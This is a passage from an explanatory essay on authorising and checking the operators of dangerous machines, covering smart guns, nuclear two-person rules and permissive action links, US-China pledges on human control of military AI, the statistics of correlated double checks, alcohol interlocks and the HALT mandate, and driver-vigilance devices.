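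The Regulation was originally due to apply from 14 January 2027, but a July 2023 correction changed the date to 20 January, as IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains. Some sources still give the older date. In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), manufacturers ask for the cybersecurity requirements to be delayed until December 2027, when the EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect, so that companies don't have to do the compliance work twice.

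The manufacturers also argue that the technical standards are arriving too late. The European Trade Union Confederation opposes a delay. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, the unions reply that the dangers of remote access have been known for years and that companies that have been unwilling to prepare so far wouldn't prepare if given more time. The manufacturers' point about standards seems fair, but it supports faster guidance at least as well as delay. An amendment in July 2026 left the date unchanged but instructs the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI systems in machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028.

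### Smart guns

The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons, but errors in recognising the user are most serious with guns. A smart gun is meant to fire only for an authorised person. The owner may die if it doesn't recognise them during an attack, and someone else may die if it fires for a child or a thief. A flat battery raises the same dilemma, because the owner can't use the gun if it stays locked, and anyone who finds it can use it if it unlocks.

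American buyers can choose from at least two biometric pistols. Biofire, a US company, announced the first deliveries of its 9mm pistol in March 2024. It has a fingerprint sensor in the grip and an infrared face sensor at the back, and either can unlock it, according to Luke C.'s *Biofire's Fire-By-Wire 9mm Smart Gun*. Lodestar's LNK9 costs $979.99, according to Biometric Update's *Lodestar launches biometric 9mm handgun into skeptical market*. It has a fingerprint reader and a keypad, and stores up to 50 authorised fingerprints.

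A third design, from Free State Firearms, relies on a radio-frequency credential that the user carries. Police1's *RFID firearms* reports that a sheriff's office in Real County, Texas, uses it when transporting prisoners, so that a prisoner who seizes the gun can't fire it. This protection depends heavily on the credential's range, because the gun detects the credential, not who is holding the gun, and in a struggle the deputy's credential may be only centimetres from the prisoner's grip.

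Biofire's system requires a match on only one of its two sensors, unlike a system that requires both a badge and a code. If each sensor missed the owner 5% of the time and the failures were independent, both would fail together once in 400 attempts. Rain or a fight could affect both sensors, though, so the failures may not be independent. Using two sensors this way also roughly doubles the chance of accepting a stranger. Storing more fingerprints raises that chance too. If a stranger's finger had a 1 in 50,000 chance of matching any one stored print, the chance of matching at least one of 50 would be about 1 in 1,000. These rates are illustrative, because the real ones are not public.

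No independently measured reliability figure appears to be public for any of the three guns. WHYY's *The first smart gun with facial and fingerprint recognition* describes a demonstration at Biofire's own range, where the company's gun fired for its chief executive and stayed locked for a reporter. *Biofire refusing to allow independent reviews of new ‘smart gun’* (Williams, 2023) reported that the company was not letting outsiders review the $1,499 gun.

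AmmoLand's *Latest Smart Gun Fail Another Reason Why Gun Owners Don’t Trust Them* (2023) claims a 50% failure rate. AmmoLand is a gun-rights site hostile to the technology, and a failed demonstration is a reason for concern but does not establish a failure rate. The Texas sheriff says his office tested its guns thoroughly, but the report gives no numbers.

Biofire's pistol is also on California's list of approved handguns, according to The Brighter Side of News' *The Rise of Smart Guns*. To be listed, a model must normally fire 600 rounds in a laboratory with no more than six malfunctions. This test provides useful evidence about the mechanism, but it was not designed to measure how often a sensor fails to recognise an owner with wet or bloody hands.

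A better method has existed in draft for ten years. The US National Institute of Justice's *Draft Test Procedures for the Gun Safety Technology Challenge* (2016) describes how to test whether the added technology makes a gun significantly less reliable. Testers would compare the gun with a similar conventional firearm, using equivalent ammunition and the same scoring.

To show with 95% confidence that a gun rejects its owner less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers would need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a rejection. They would have to repeat this with gloves, in rain and in darkness to get the same assurance for each condition. Testing for false acceptance would also need many different people, because a gun that rejects one stranger 3,000 times may still accept another.

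Whether a smart gun is worth buying depends on the owner's circumstances as well as the gun's reliability. Anyone can fire a conventional handgun, so a smart gun that stopped 99% of unauthorised users would be a large improvement in a house with small children. The same gun might be a bad choice for an adult who lives alone and fears an attack, because that owner gains less from the lock and still risks the gun failing to recognise them. Gun owners seem to worry a lot about that risk. In a Johns Hopkins survey cited by Biometric Update, 79% supported dealers offering both conventional and smart guns, but 70% doubted that the technology would work when needed, and only 18% said they were likely to buy a smart gun given the extra cost.

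## Requiring a second person or a code held elsewhere

Most credentials let one person operate a machine alone, as a smart gun does for its owner. That person can then carry out a harmful operation by mistake or out of malice. Where the harm could be catastrophic, designers sometimes divide the authority among several people who are present, or between those people and someone elsewhere.

Requiring a second person is usually called the two-person rule. A bank applies it by fitting a vault with two locks and giving each key to a different employee. Two locks are better than one code split in half, because an employee who knows three digits of a six-digit code has only 1,000 combinations left to try instead of a million. The rule assumes that the two employees won't conspire and that neither can force the other to help.

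Requiring a code held elsewhere guards against everyone on the site acting together, and against a thief who has taken it over. On American ballistic-missile submarines, some launch keys are in safes that nobody aboard can open until the combination arrives with the launch order. The drawback is that if the order doesn't get through, the crew can't launch even when they should.

### How a Minuteman crew launches a missile

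Launching the Minuteman, America's land-based nuclear missile, requires both a second person and a code held elsewhere. Two officers staff an underground launch control centre. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile*, a history of a missile field in South Dakota, describes their routine in detail.

At the start of a shift, each of the two launch officers puts their own padlock on a metal box containing the launch keys, so neither can open it alone. A launch order would arrive as a coded message. The officers compare its code with one in a locked-away, sealed envelope called an authenticator, and continue only if both agree that the codes match. Each then takes a key, the deputy arms the missiles, and the commander counts down. They have to turn their keys at the same moment. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the switches are 12 feet apart, so one person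 can't turn both.

Even then, no missile leaves its silo until a second "vote" arrives from another control centre or an airborne command post. Published accounts differ on small points, such as whether the officers open the box before or after verifying the message, and the equipment has changed. In the Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*, Wiese describes a newer version in which a code must enable the missile before the crew turn a key and three switches together. A 2015 photograph in Air Force Global Strike Command's *MAF life* shows the two locks still in use on a safe of launch codes in Montana.

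The later barriers stop larger groups. The padlocks stop one officer from taking both keys, and the distance between the switches stops an officer who has obtained both anyway. The second vote stops two officers working together. The enabling code stops even several crews, provided that none of them has it.

Besides preventing a launch that the president hasn't ordered, which it calls "nuclear surety", the Air Force also wants to be able to launch when the president has ordered it, which it calls "positive control". Other centres can therefore override a single centre that tries to block an authorised launch. If every crew in the complex were compromised, an aircraft could launch the missiles by radio.

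According to the U.S. Department of War, the two officers rest in turn and at least one is always awake, so they don't watch each other all the time. A padlock and a distant switch still stop one officer from acting alone while the other is asleep, but both must be awake and thinking to judge whether a message is genuine.

### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a code lock built into or attached to a nuclear weapon. It prevents anyone from arming or launching the weapon without the right code. A higher authority keeps the code until it decides to release it.

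The United States introduced these locks mainly because it had stationed nuclear weapons in allied countries in Europe. Without a lock, a local commander, the host country's forces or an invading army might have been able to use a weapon they held. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons in Europe, and the conversion cost $23 million. Military leaders had resisted, partly because a faulty lock could disable a weapon in a crisis. But the locks also let the United States spread its weapons more widely, since capturing one no longer meant being able to fire it.

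The earliest locks used a combination of three numbers. The most advanced type has a 12-digit code and disables the weapon after a series of wrong attempts. If it allowed ten attempts, a thief's chance of guessing the code would be one in 100 billion.

Even a long code gives no protection against people who know it. Bruce Blair, a nuclear-security researcher and former launch officer, said that the Air Force's Strategic Air Command kept all the Minuteman codes set to eight zeros until 1977 because it feared being unable to get the codes in time. But the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. If Blair was right, the lock gave no protection against the launch crews, who were among the people it was meant to restrain.

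A permissive action link can't stop a thief from dismantling a weapon for its nuclear material. Against someone with skilled engineers and plenty of time, it is probably more a delay than a permanent barrier. Whoever controls the codes also gains a veto over whoever has the weapon. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with a large nuclear arsenal on its territory but couldn't readily use it, because Russia controlled the codes and the command system. When American officials considered offering the technology to Pakistan, the Pakistanis worried that it might contain a hidden "kill switch".

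The most serious limitation is that the lock can't prevent misuse by the people who are entitled to release the code.

### An authentic order can still be unwise

The launch crew's checks establish that an order is authentic, meaning that it comes from someone entitled to give it. In the United States that person is the president, and no second official has to agree. If the president orders an attack in a rage or because of a false warning, the code is still valid and both officers will find that it matches. Adding more officers would not help, because they would all be checking the same code.

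In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. It had some reason not to want crews to judge this. Two officers underground have little information about the crisis, and an enemy might doubt a deterrent that depends on their opinion of the president. The Air Force screens crews partly for their willingness to turn the keys when ordered.

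However, these reasons don't apply to a vice-president or defence secretary, who could see the same intelligence as the president. Requiring one of them to agree would make a reckless launch less likely. It would also make retaliation more likely to fail, because the second official might be dead or out of contact, and a missile takes only about half an hour to reach its target. One compromise is to require the second agreement only for a first strike, when there would usually be more time.

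An ordinary two-person check can test both whether an order is genuine and whether it makes sense, if the second person has the necessary knowledge and authority. A pharmacist, for example, checks that a doctor signed the prescription and that the dose makes sense, and can refuse to dispense it.

### What the United States and China have agreed

On 16 November 2024, presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

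The statement concerns who makes the final decision. It doesn't mention AI in early-warning systems or AI that recommends a response, so a president who launched because of an AI system's false alarm would still have complied with it.

A UN General Assembly resolution in 2025 went further and demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The nine opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain and France, but not China.

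The US and China returned to the subject in September 2026, when President Trump hosted Xi in Washington. They agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the Chinese government's summary also affirmed that AI must stay under human control. She classes the dialogue and a planned channel for reporting incidents as confidence-building measures because neither includes enforcement or verification.

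In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US-China dialogue on AI had begun and that he expected it to cover ways of keeping human judgement in command of AI, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

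Bessent described a broader commitment the next day, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so its exact terms are unclear.

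The wording matters because the two governments could use the same phrase for very different arrangements. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control", a term for enough control that a system's conduct responds to human reasons and a responsible person can be identified. He also wants explicit bans on AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems. Neither government had endorsed his proposals when The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reported them in September. Traditional arms control offers little to build on, since New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. But Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026)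 suggests that countries may agree more easily on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear questions.

### How much a second checker helps

One person's involvement would satisfy the commitment Bessent described. Other rules require two people, as the EU's AI Act does for certain biometric identifications. The second person adds less the more often the two make the same mistakes.

Let p be the probability that each checker misses a fault, and r the correlation between their errors. If r is 0, one checker's miss gives no information about the other's. If r is 1, they always miss the same faults. The first checker misses a fault with probability p, and when that happens the second also misses it with probability p + r(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives:

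probability that both miss = p² + r·p(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, 1% of faults get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, because the second checker catches 45% of the faults that the first missed instead of 90%.

Correlation between checkers' errors matters even more when the checkers are good. If each misses 1% of faults, adding a second checker reduces the risk of missing a fault by a factor of 100 if their errors are independent, but only by about half if the correlation is 0.5.

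A second veto also increases false refusals. If each checker wrongly refuses a sound request with probability q, and these errors have correlation r, the probability that at least one refuses is 2q − q² − r·q(1 − q). With q at 5%, one checker blocks 50 of every 1,000 sound requests. Two independent checkers block about 98, and two with a correlation of 0.5 block about 74. Correlated checkers block fewer sound requests because they tend to refuse the same ones, but they also let dangerous requests through more often.

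| Who must approve | Dangerous requests approved | Sound requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 5% |
| Both of two, independent | 1% | 9.75% |
| Both of two, correlation 0.5 | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| Any two of three, independent | 2.8% | 0.7% |

The last row shows why some organisations accept approval from any two members of a larger group. No single checker can then block a sound request through a mistake or absence, or approve a dangerous one through carelessness. Minuteman launches use a similar rule, in which the second vote can come from any of several places. This approach requires a third checker, and it helps less if all three tend to make the same mistakes.

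### Why two checkers often make the same mistake

Checkers' errors become correlated when they read the same faulty display, share the same training or hear each other's answer first. Working together can also make each person try less hard, which psychologists call social loafing. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, asked people to shout as loudly as they could. When people believed one other person was shouting with them, they made about 82% as much noise as when they believed they were alone.

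Shouting is a very different task from checking, but a similar loss of effort could cancel the benefit of a second checker. If having a partner raised each person's miss rate from 10% to 20%, and their errors had a correlation of 0.4, the pair would miss 10.4% of faults, slightly more than the 10% missed by one careful person working alone.

Hospitals provide more direct evidence, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, but only 36 received an independent one. In more than 90% of cases, one nurse shared information that could influence the other, for example by stating the expected dose.

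Where the hospital required double checks, the researchers found no clear link between doing them and making fewer errors. The result was compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error to an increase of about a fifth, so it is weak evidence that double checking fails. The study does provide good evidence that nurses rarely double check independently.

Double checking caught more errors than single checking in a randomised simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018), *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*. Nurses caught a wrong vial every time with a double check and 54% of the time with a single check. For a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, the figures were 33% and 9%. The trial was small, and people may be more careful in a simulation than on a busy ward. It still suggests that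 a second person can help a great deal, even though two nurses missed the dosing error most of the time. A hospital could make the check more independent by having the second nurse calculate the dose from the prescription before seeing the first nurse's answer.

In aviation, the second person may notice a mistake and still defer to a senior colleague. *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers, 1978 Through 1990* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 1994) covers 37 major accidents. In 31 of them, a crew member failed to monitor or challenge another's error. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally. Junior pilots may have found it hard to correct their captains, but captains may also have taken the more difficult flights. The study can't show how often monitoring works,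 because it excludes flights on which a first officer spoke up in time to prevent an accident.

The people a check relies on can also cooperate to defeat it. According to the National Park Service, a Minuteman officer wanted to listen to a football game over the radio system used for unannounced checks, so he arranged for an officer at another centre to answer the checks for him. This was harmless, but the second launch vote depends on officers in different centres not making this kind of arrangement.

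A second person also has to understand the work. In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the aircraft. Europe's aviation regulator responded by having a flight attendant enter the cockpit whenever a pilot left, although German airlines had dropped the practice by 2017. A flight attendant could open the door for the captain, but might not notice that the remaining pilot had set the autopilot to descend. The US Air Force's two-person rule for nuclear weapons is stricter, because each person must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other.

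## Checking that the operator is sober, awake and present

Most machines have only one operator, so there is no second crew member who might notice that the operator is drunk or asleep. Credentials don't help either, because a driving licence remains valid when its holder is drunk. The machine has to test the operator's condition, either once before the operation starts or repeatedly until it ends.

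### How a breath-alcohol interlock works

The best-studied check of this kind is the breath-alcohol interlock. Courts and licensing authorities mostly impose it on people convicted of drink-driving, usually for 6 to 24 months, according to The Community Guide's *Ignition Interlocks Recommended to Prevent Impaired Driving Re-Arrests*, a summary of American public-health evidence.

1. Sample. The driver blows steadily into a mouthpiece for several seconds. The device needs air from deep in the lungs, where alcohol passes out of the blood, so it rejects a short puff.
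2. Reading. Part of the sample enters a fuel cell, a small chamber with two platinum electrodes. Alcohol oxidises at one of them, which produces an electric current that rises with the amount of alcohol.
3. Threshold. The device converts the current into an estimate of blood alcohol and compares it with a limit, usually 0.02 to 0.04 grams per decilitre. The legal limit in most US states is 0.08.
4. Start. If the estimate is below the limit, the device lets the starter motor run. Otherwise the driver has to wait several minutes before trying again.
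5. Retests. At random times during the drive, the device signals for another sample, and the driver has a few minutes to pull over and give one. A failed or missed retest may set off the horn or lights, but it doesn't cut the engine.
6. Log. The device stores the results, including failed and missed tests. The driver brings the car in for service, typically every 30 days, and a technician downloads the data.

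The fuel cell responds to few substances other than alcohol, but it can't distinguish between alcohol from the lungs and alcohol in the mouth. A sober driver who has just used mouthwash may therefore fail the test. The residue usually fades within about 15 minutes, so the driver can usually pass by trying again after that.

A harder problem is that the driver may get someone else to blow. The first interlock with a breath test, introduced in 1970, had little protection against this. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) describes several features that manufacturers added from the 1990s. Some devices require the driver to hum while blowing, which takes practice, so an untrained friend will probably fail. Others detect air that has been filtered to remove the alcohol. The random retests catch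 a driver who has a friend start the car and then drives off without them, or who starts sober and drinks on the way. Many newer models also photograph the person blowing.

None of this stops an offender from driving another car. If the log shows that the car has hardly moved for months, that is some evidence that its owner is driving something else.

### Reoffending and fatal crashes

Interlocks greatly reduce reoffending while they are in the car. Elder and colleagues reviewed 15 studies, most of which compared offenders with an interlock to offenders with a suspended licence. In nine studies of installed devices, the median risk of re-arrest for drink-driving was a quarter of the comparison group's. After removal, it was 93% of the comparison group's, so the benefit had almost disappeared.

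People who accept an interlock may differ from those who don't, and in several of the studies they were older or had higher incomes. One trial avoided this problem by assigning offenders at random to an interlock programme. Only 64% of them had a device installed, but re-arrests in the whole group were 64% lower than in the control group. The difference disappeared once the interlock period ended. The rise in re-arrests after removal is also evidence that the device had reduced them, because the drivers were the same people. Elder and colleagues suggest keeping the interlock until a driver has gone several months without a failed test, instead of removing it on a fixed date.

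The evidence on crashes is weaker. In Quebec, repeat offenders with interlocks had about half as many single-vehicle night-time crashes, a common proxy for alcohol-related ones, as a comparison group with suspended licences, though the difference could have been due to chance. But they had more than twice as many crashes overall, probably because they were driving legally and often. In California, interlock users had 84% more crashes than their comparison group, but about as many as ordinary drivers.

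Generally fewer than 10% of eligible offenders join an interlock programme, partly because many prefer a suspended licence and then drive illegally. When the alternative was home arrest with electronic monitoring, about two-thirds chose the interlock. New Mexico made interlocks compulsory for all convicted drink-drivers, but in 2006 only 25% of the drivers it caught had been placed on one.

Three studies estimate how state interlock requirements affect fatal crashes, and their results differ considerably. Kaufman and Wiebe (2016) compared 18 states that required interlocks for everyone convicted of drink-driving with 32 that didn't, using data from 1999 to 2013. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates such studies, reports their estimates as 4.7 deaths per 100,000 people in alcohol-related crashes with the requirement and 5.5 without it, a difference of 15%. The review *Motor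 Vehicle Safety* notes that the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.8 was wide, from 0.1 to 1.5.

McGinty and colleagues (2017) found a smaller effect. CNN (2017) reported that mandatory laws were associated with a 7% fall in fatal crashes involving a driver at or above the legal limit, or about 1,250 crashes prevented between 1982 and 2013. Guohua Li, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, called the effects "quite modest".

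*State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes* (Teoh, Fell and colleagues, 2021) gives the largest estimate, using data from 2001 to 2019. Compared with no interlock law, laws requiring interlocks for all offenders were associated with 26% fewer drivers over the legal alcohol limit in fatal crashes. The reduction was 20% for laws covering only repeat offenders and those with very high readings, and 9% for laws covering only repeat offenders.

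Part of the difference is due to method. McGinty's team adjusted for the national rate of alcohol-impaired fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues point out that the laws may have lowered that rate, so adjusting for it would hide some of the laws' benefit. Teoh's team instead adjusted for the number of drivers in fatal crashes with no impaired driver, in the same state and quarter, which should account for changes in traffic and car safety. But they had no measure of policing, so if a state passed an interlock law and also arrested more drunk drivers, the law could look more effective than it was.

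The devices alone probably can't explain a 26% fall. Elder and colleagues cite estimates that 35 to 40% of drinking drivers killed in crashes have a previous drink-driving offence. Suppose 40% of the impaired drivers in fatal crashes had a previous offence, a quarter of those had an interlock, and it prevented three-quarters of their drunk trips. The number of impaired drivers in fatal crashes would fall by only 7.5%. Even this estimate is generous, because many of the previous offences are older than any interlock order. The rest of the fall would have to come from people who drink less before driving because they fear having to install an interlock, which Teoh and colleagues consider possible, or from other changes in the same states.

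### The American plan for every new car

Interlock programmes don't reach drunk drivers the police have never caught. Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law, also known as the HALT Drunk Driving Act, is meant to reach them by requiring prevention technology in all new passenger cars. The technology can monitor driving for signs of impairment, detect blood alcohol at or above the legal limit, or do both. If it detects either, it must prevent or limit the car's operation.

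The law also requires the detection to be passive, which the road-safety agency NHTSA takes to mean that it works without direct action by the occupants. An ordinary interlock doesn't qualify because the driver has to blow into it.

Before breath interlocks, inventors built prototypes that tested a driver's performance, such as the "Quick Key", which measured reaction time. Sober people's performance varied so much that these devices produced many false alarms, and developers turned to measuring alcohol instead.

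NHTSA and a carmakers' coalition have been developing two types of passive alcohol sensor since 2008. One analyses the driver's breath in the cabin air, and the other shines infrared light into a fingertip to measure alcohol in the tissue. The breath sensor has to distinguish the driver's breath from a drunk passenger's, a problem that a mouthpiece avoids.

In December 2024 the developers expected to have a breath sensor ready for licensing by the end of 2025, with another 18 to 24 months needed to build it into cars, according to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024). NHTSA's next report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), published in February, describes the sensors as not yet ready for cars sold to the public. It also explains that before NHTSA can require a sensor, the law requires an objective test that lets manufacturers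 know in advance whether a car will pass. NHTSA has therefore built a prototype device that imitates the breath of a drunk person.

The final rule was due in November 2024, and the law allows an extension of up to three years. Jalopnik's *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* traces online claims that every car will have a "kill switch" in 2027 to this timetable. NHTSA has given no date. It had not formally proposed a rule by 24 October 2026, according to The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), an opinion column critical of the mandate. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against removing the law's funding, so the requirement remains in force, but there is no standard to implement it.

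### What 99.9% accuracy would mean

In its February report, NHTSA warns that even 99.9% accuracy could cause "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, because Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips annually. Newspapers and campaigners have often repeated this warning, but a 0.1% error rate over 227 billion trips would produce 227 million errors, which is above NHTSA's range.

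The agency counted both sober drivers wrongly stopped and impaired drivers wrongly allowed to drive, but shows no calculation. The trip figure is a projection from a survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), a motoring research charity, in which drivers averaged 2.44 trips a day. Missed drunk drivers can't account for the agency's total, since 0.1% of the 127 million impaired trips it cites is only 127,000.

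NHTSA may have been thinking of the early years of a mandate. If equipped cars made between 1% and 10% of all trips, an error rate of 0.1% would give 2.3 million to 23 million errors. The agency may instead have made a mistake. With the technology in every car, the total would be about 227 million, well above the range it gave.

A driver who makes 2.44 trips a day makes about 890 a year. If the technology wrongly stopped 0.1% of sober trips, a driver who never drank would be stranded almost once a year. At an error rate of one in 10,000, that driver would be stranded about once in 11 years, but about 62,000 drivers across the country would still be stranded every day.

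The share of stopped drivers who are sober depends heavily on the base rate, the share of trips with an impaired driver. Suppose the base rate is 1 in 500 and the technology detects 99% of impaired drivers. In 500,000 trips, it stops 990 of the 1,000 impaired drivers. If it correctly passes 99.9% of the 499,000 sober drivers, it wrongly stops 499, so about a third of the 1,489 stopped drivers are sober. If it correctly passes only 99%, it wrongly stops 4,990, and about 83% of the stopped drivers are sober.

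The share of sober drivers who correctly pass is called the specificity. With base rate b, detection rate d and specificity s, the general formula is:

share of stopped drivers who are sober = (1 − b)(1 − s) ÷ [(1 − b)(1 − s) + b × d]

The assumed base rate of 1 in 500 may be too high. CDC, the US public-health agency, estimates that adults drove after drinking too much 125 million times in 2020, slightly below the figure NHTSA uses. Out of 227 billion trips, that is about 1 in 1,800. However, the estimate relies on a survey in which people reported their own behaviour, and the question was about having had "perhaps too much to drink", not being over the legal limit.

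| Specificity | Sober share of stopped drivers, base rate 1 in 500 | Sober share of stopped drivers, base rate 1 in 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 83% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 34% | 65% |
| 99.99% | 5% | 15% |

The same sensor does much better in the cars of convicted offenders. If they had drunk too much on 1 in 20 of their attempts to drive, only about 16% of the drivers stopped by a sensor with 99% specificity would be sober. A device can therefore work well in an interlock programme and still be unsuitable for fitting to all cars.

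"Sober" in this calculation means below the limit, and some sober drivers are more likely to be stopped than others. NHTSA is particularly concerned about errors near the limit, which means many of the people wrongly stopped might be at 0.07 after a few drinks. Stopping them is still an error under the law, but probably less harmful than stranding someone who has drunk nothing.

### Switches that a person must keep holding

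A test before a trip can't detect a driver who falls asleep an hour later. Railways have long used a dead man's switch, a handle or pedal that the driver must keep pressed. If the driver collapses and releases it, the brakes come on.

A dead man's pedal detects only pressure, so an unconscious driver can keep it held down. In January 2003 a train driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack at the controls, and the weight of his legs probably held the pedal in place. The train derailed on a curve at almost twice the speed limit, killing seven people, including the driver. The guard had an emergency brake but didn't stop the train in time.

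A vigilance device requires the driver to act, which a slumped driver can't do. If the driver hasn't touched a control for perhaps a minute, a light comes on and then a buzzer sounds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the train brakes. With a 60-second interval and ten seconds of warnings, a train at 160 kilometres an hour travels about 3 kilometres before it brakes. A shorter interval would reduce this distance but interrupt the driver more often. Even at one press a minute, a driver could press the button 480 times in an eight-hour shift, and some may learn to do it by reflex while half asleep.

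In a robot cell, the worker holding the portable control unit is usually awake, and the main danger is that something goes wrong too fast for them to find a stop button. A frightened worker may drop the unit or clench it, and an electric shock can also make the hand clench. With a simple two-position switch, clenching would keep the robot moving towards the person trying to stop it.

An enabling device allows motion only while the worker holds it halfway in. As the worker relaxes after a full squeeze, the device passes through the halfway position again, which could restart the robot. To prevent this, the device stays off until the worker has let go completely. To move the robot, the worker must also give a separate movement command while holding the device halfway.

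The halfway position is tiring to hold for long, and some workers tape or tie the switch in place. The controller then receives the same signal as from a careful grip. The device also protects only the person holding it, so each person in the cell needs one.

### Cameras that watch the driver

Some driver-assistance systems check that the driver's hands are on the steering wheel by measuring small turning forces on it. Some drivers have defeated this check by hanging a weight on the rim. A camera that watches the driver's face is harder to fool. Most of these cameras use infrared light, so they work at night, and software tracks the driver's eyelids, gaze direction and head position. Long eyelid closures suggest drowsiness, and long glances away from the road suggest distraction.

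Some transport operators use such cameras to make up for the weakness of older switches. In November 2016 a London tram overturned on a sharp bend at Sandilands in Croydon, killing seven people. Investigators concluded that the driver had probably lost awareness, perhaps by falling asleep briefly, and the tram's dead man's switch had not prevented the accident. London's trams now have a device that monitors the driver's eyes and vibrates the seat if the eyes close for too long.

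The EU's General Safety Regulation has required drowsiness warnings in all new cars since July 2024 and distraction warnings since 7 July 2026. Cars can detect drowsiness from how the driver steers, but they generally need a camera to detect where the driver is looking. Above 50 kilometres an hour, the car must warn a driver who looks down, for example at a phone, for more than about 3.5 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels almost 100 metres in that time. The US regulator NHTSA sees a risk that drivers will take such a limit as permission to look away for slightly less time.

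These European systems only warn the driver, so a false alarm is annoying but doesn't strand anyone. The Regulation also requires new cars to be designed so that an alcohol interlock is easy to add, but it doesn't require the interlock itself.

Detecting alcohol with a camera is harder than detecting sleep, because a drunk driver's eyes may be open and on the road. NHTSA reviewed 331 technologies and found no commercial product that could identify alcohol impairment while a person was driving. By February 2026, the agency knew of one company, Seeing Machines, that had announced a plan to put a camera system for this purpose into production cars.

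Road trials of alcohol sensors are also at an early stage. Several state road-safety offices have put the jointly developed breath sensors in government vehicles, but the driver has to breathe towards the sensor. The trials are collecting data for a passive version and don't yet show how well one would work.

### Stranded drivers, privacy and lives saved

Supporters of the American mandate argue mainly that delay will lead to more deaths. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes involving a driver at or above the legal alcohol limit. A drunk driver killed Rana Abbas Taylor's sister, brother-in-law and their three children in 2019, and the law is named after the family. In The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*, she says that when manufacturers ask for more time, families take it to mean that more people must die first.

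Prototypes of the technology exist, but NHTSA knows of none whose developers even claim to come close to 99.9% accuracy. The *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026), from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), goes well beyond the agency's evidence in claiming that the technology "already exists today" and wouldn't affect sober drivers.

Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who led the attempt to remove the funding, gives the example of a mother whose car shuts down after she swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet. This is a reasonable objection to judging drivers by how they steer, but an alcohol sensor wouldn't react to a swerve. NHTSA recognises that stopping a moving car could cause a collision or leave an impaired driver stranded somewhere unfamiliar. Blocking the car before it moves avoids the collision, but it can still strand a sober driver.

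Massie also asks how a driver could appeal, according to The Blaze's *Republicans speak out against 'kill switch' mandate for all new cars* (2026). One answer would be to offer a conventional breath test to anyone the passive sensor stops. In the earlier example, the sensor stopped 990 impaired drivers and 499 sober ones. If the breath test cleared 95% of the sober drivers and 1% of the impaired ones, about 25 of the 1,005 drivers still blocked would be sober. The improvement would be smaller if both tests made the same mistakes. Blowing into a mouthpiece would correct an error caused by a drunk passenger's breath, but perhaps not one caused by mouthwash. A drunk driver could also ask a sober passenger to blow. Section 24220 requires the detection to be passive, but its definition doesn't rule out a second test afterwards.

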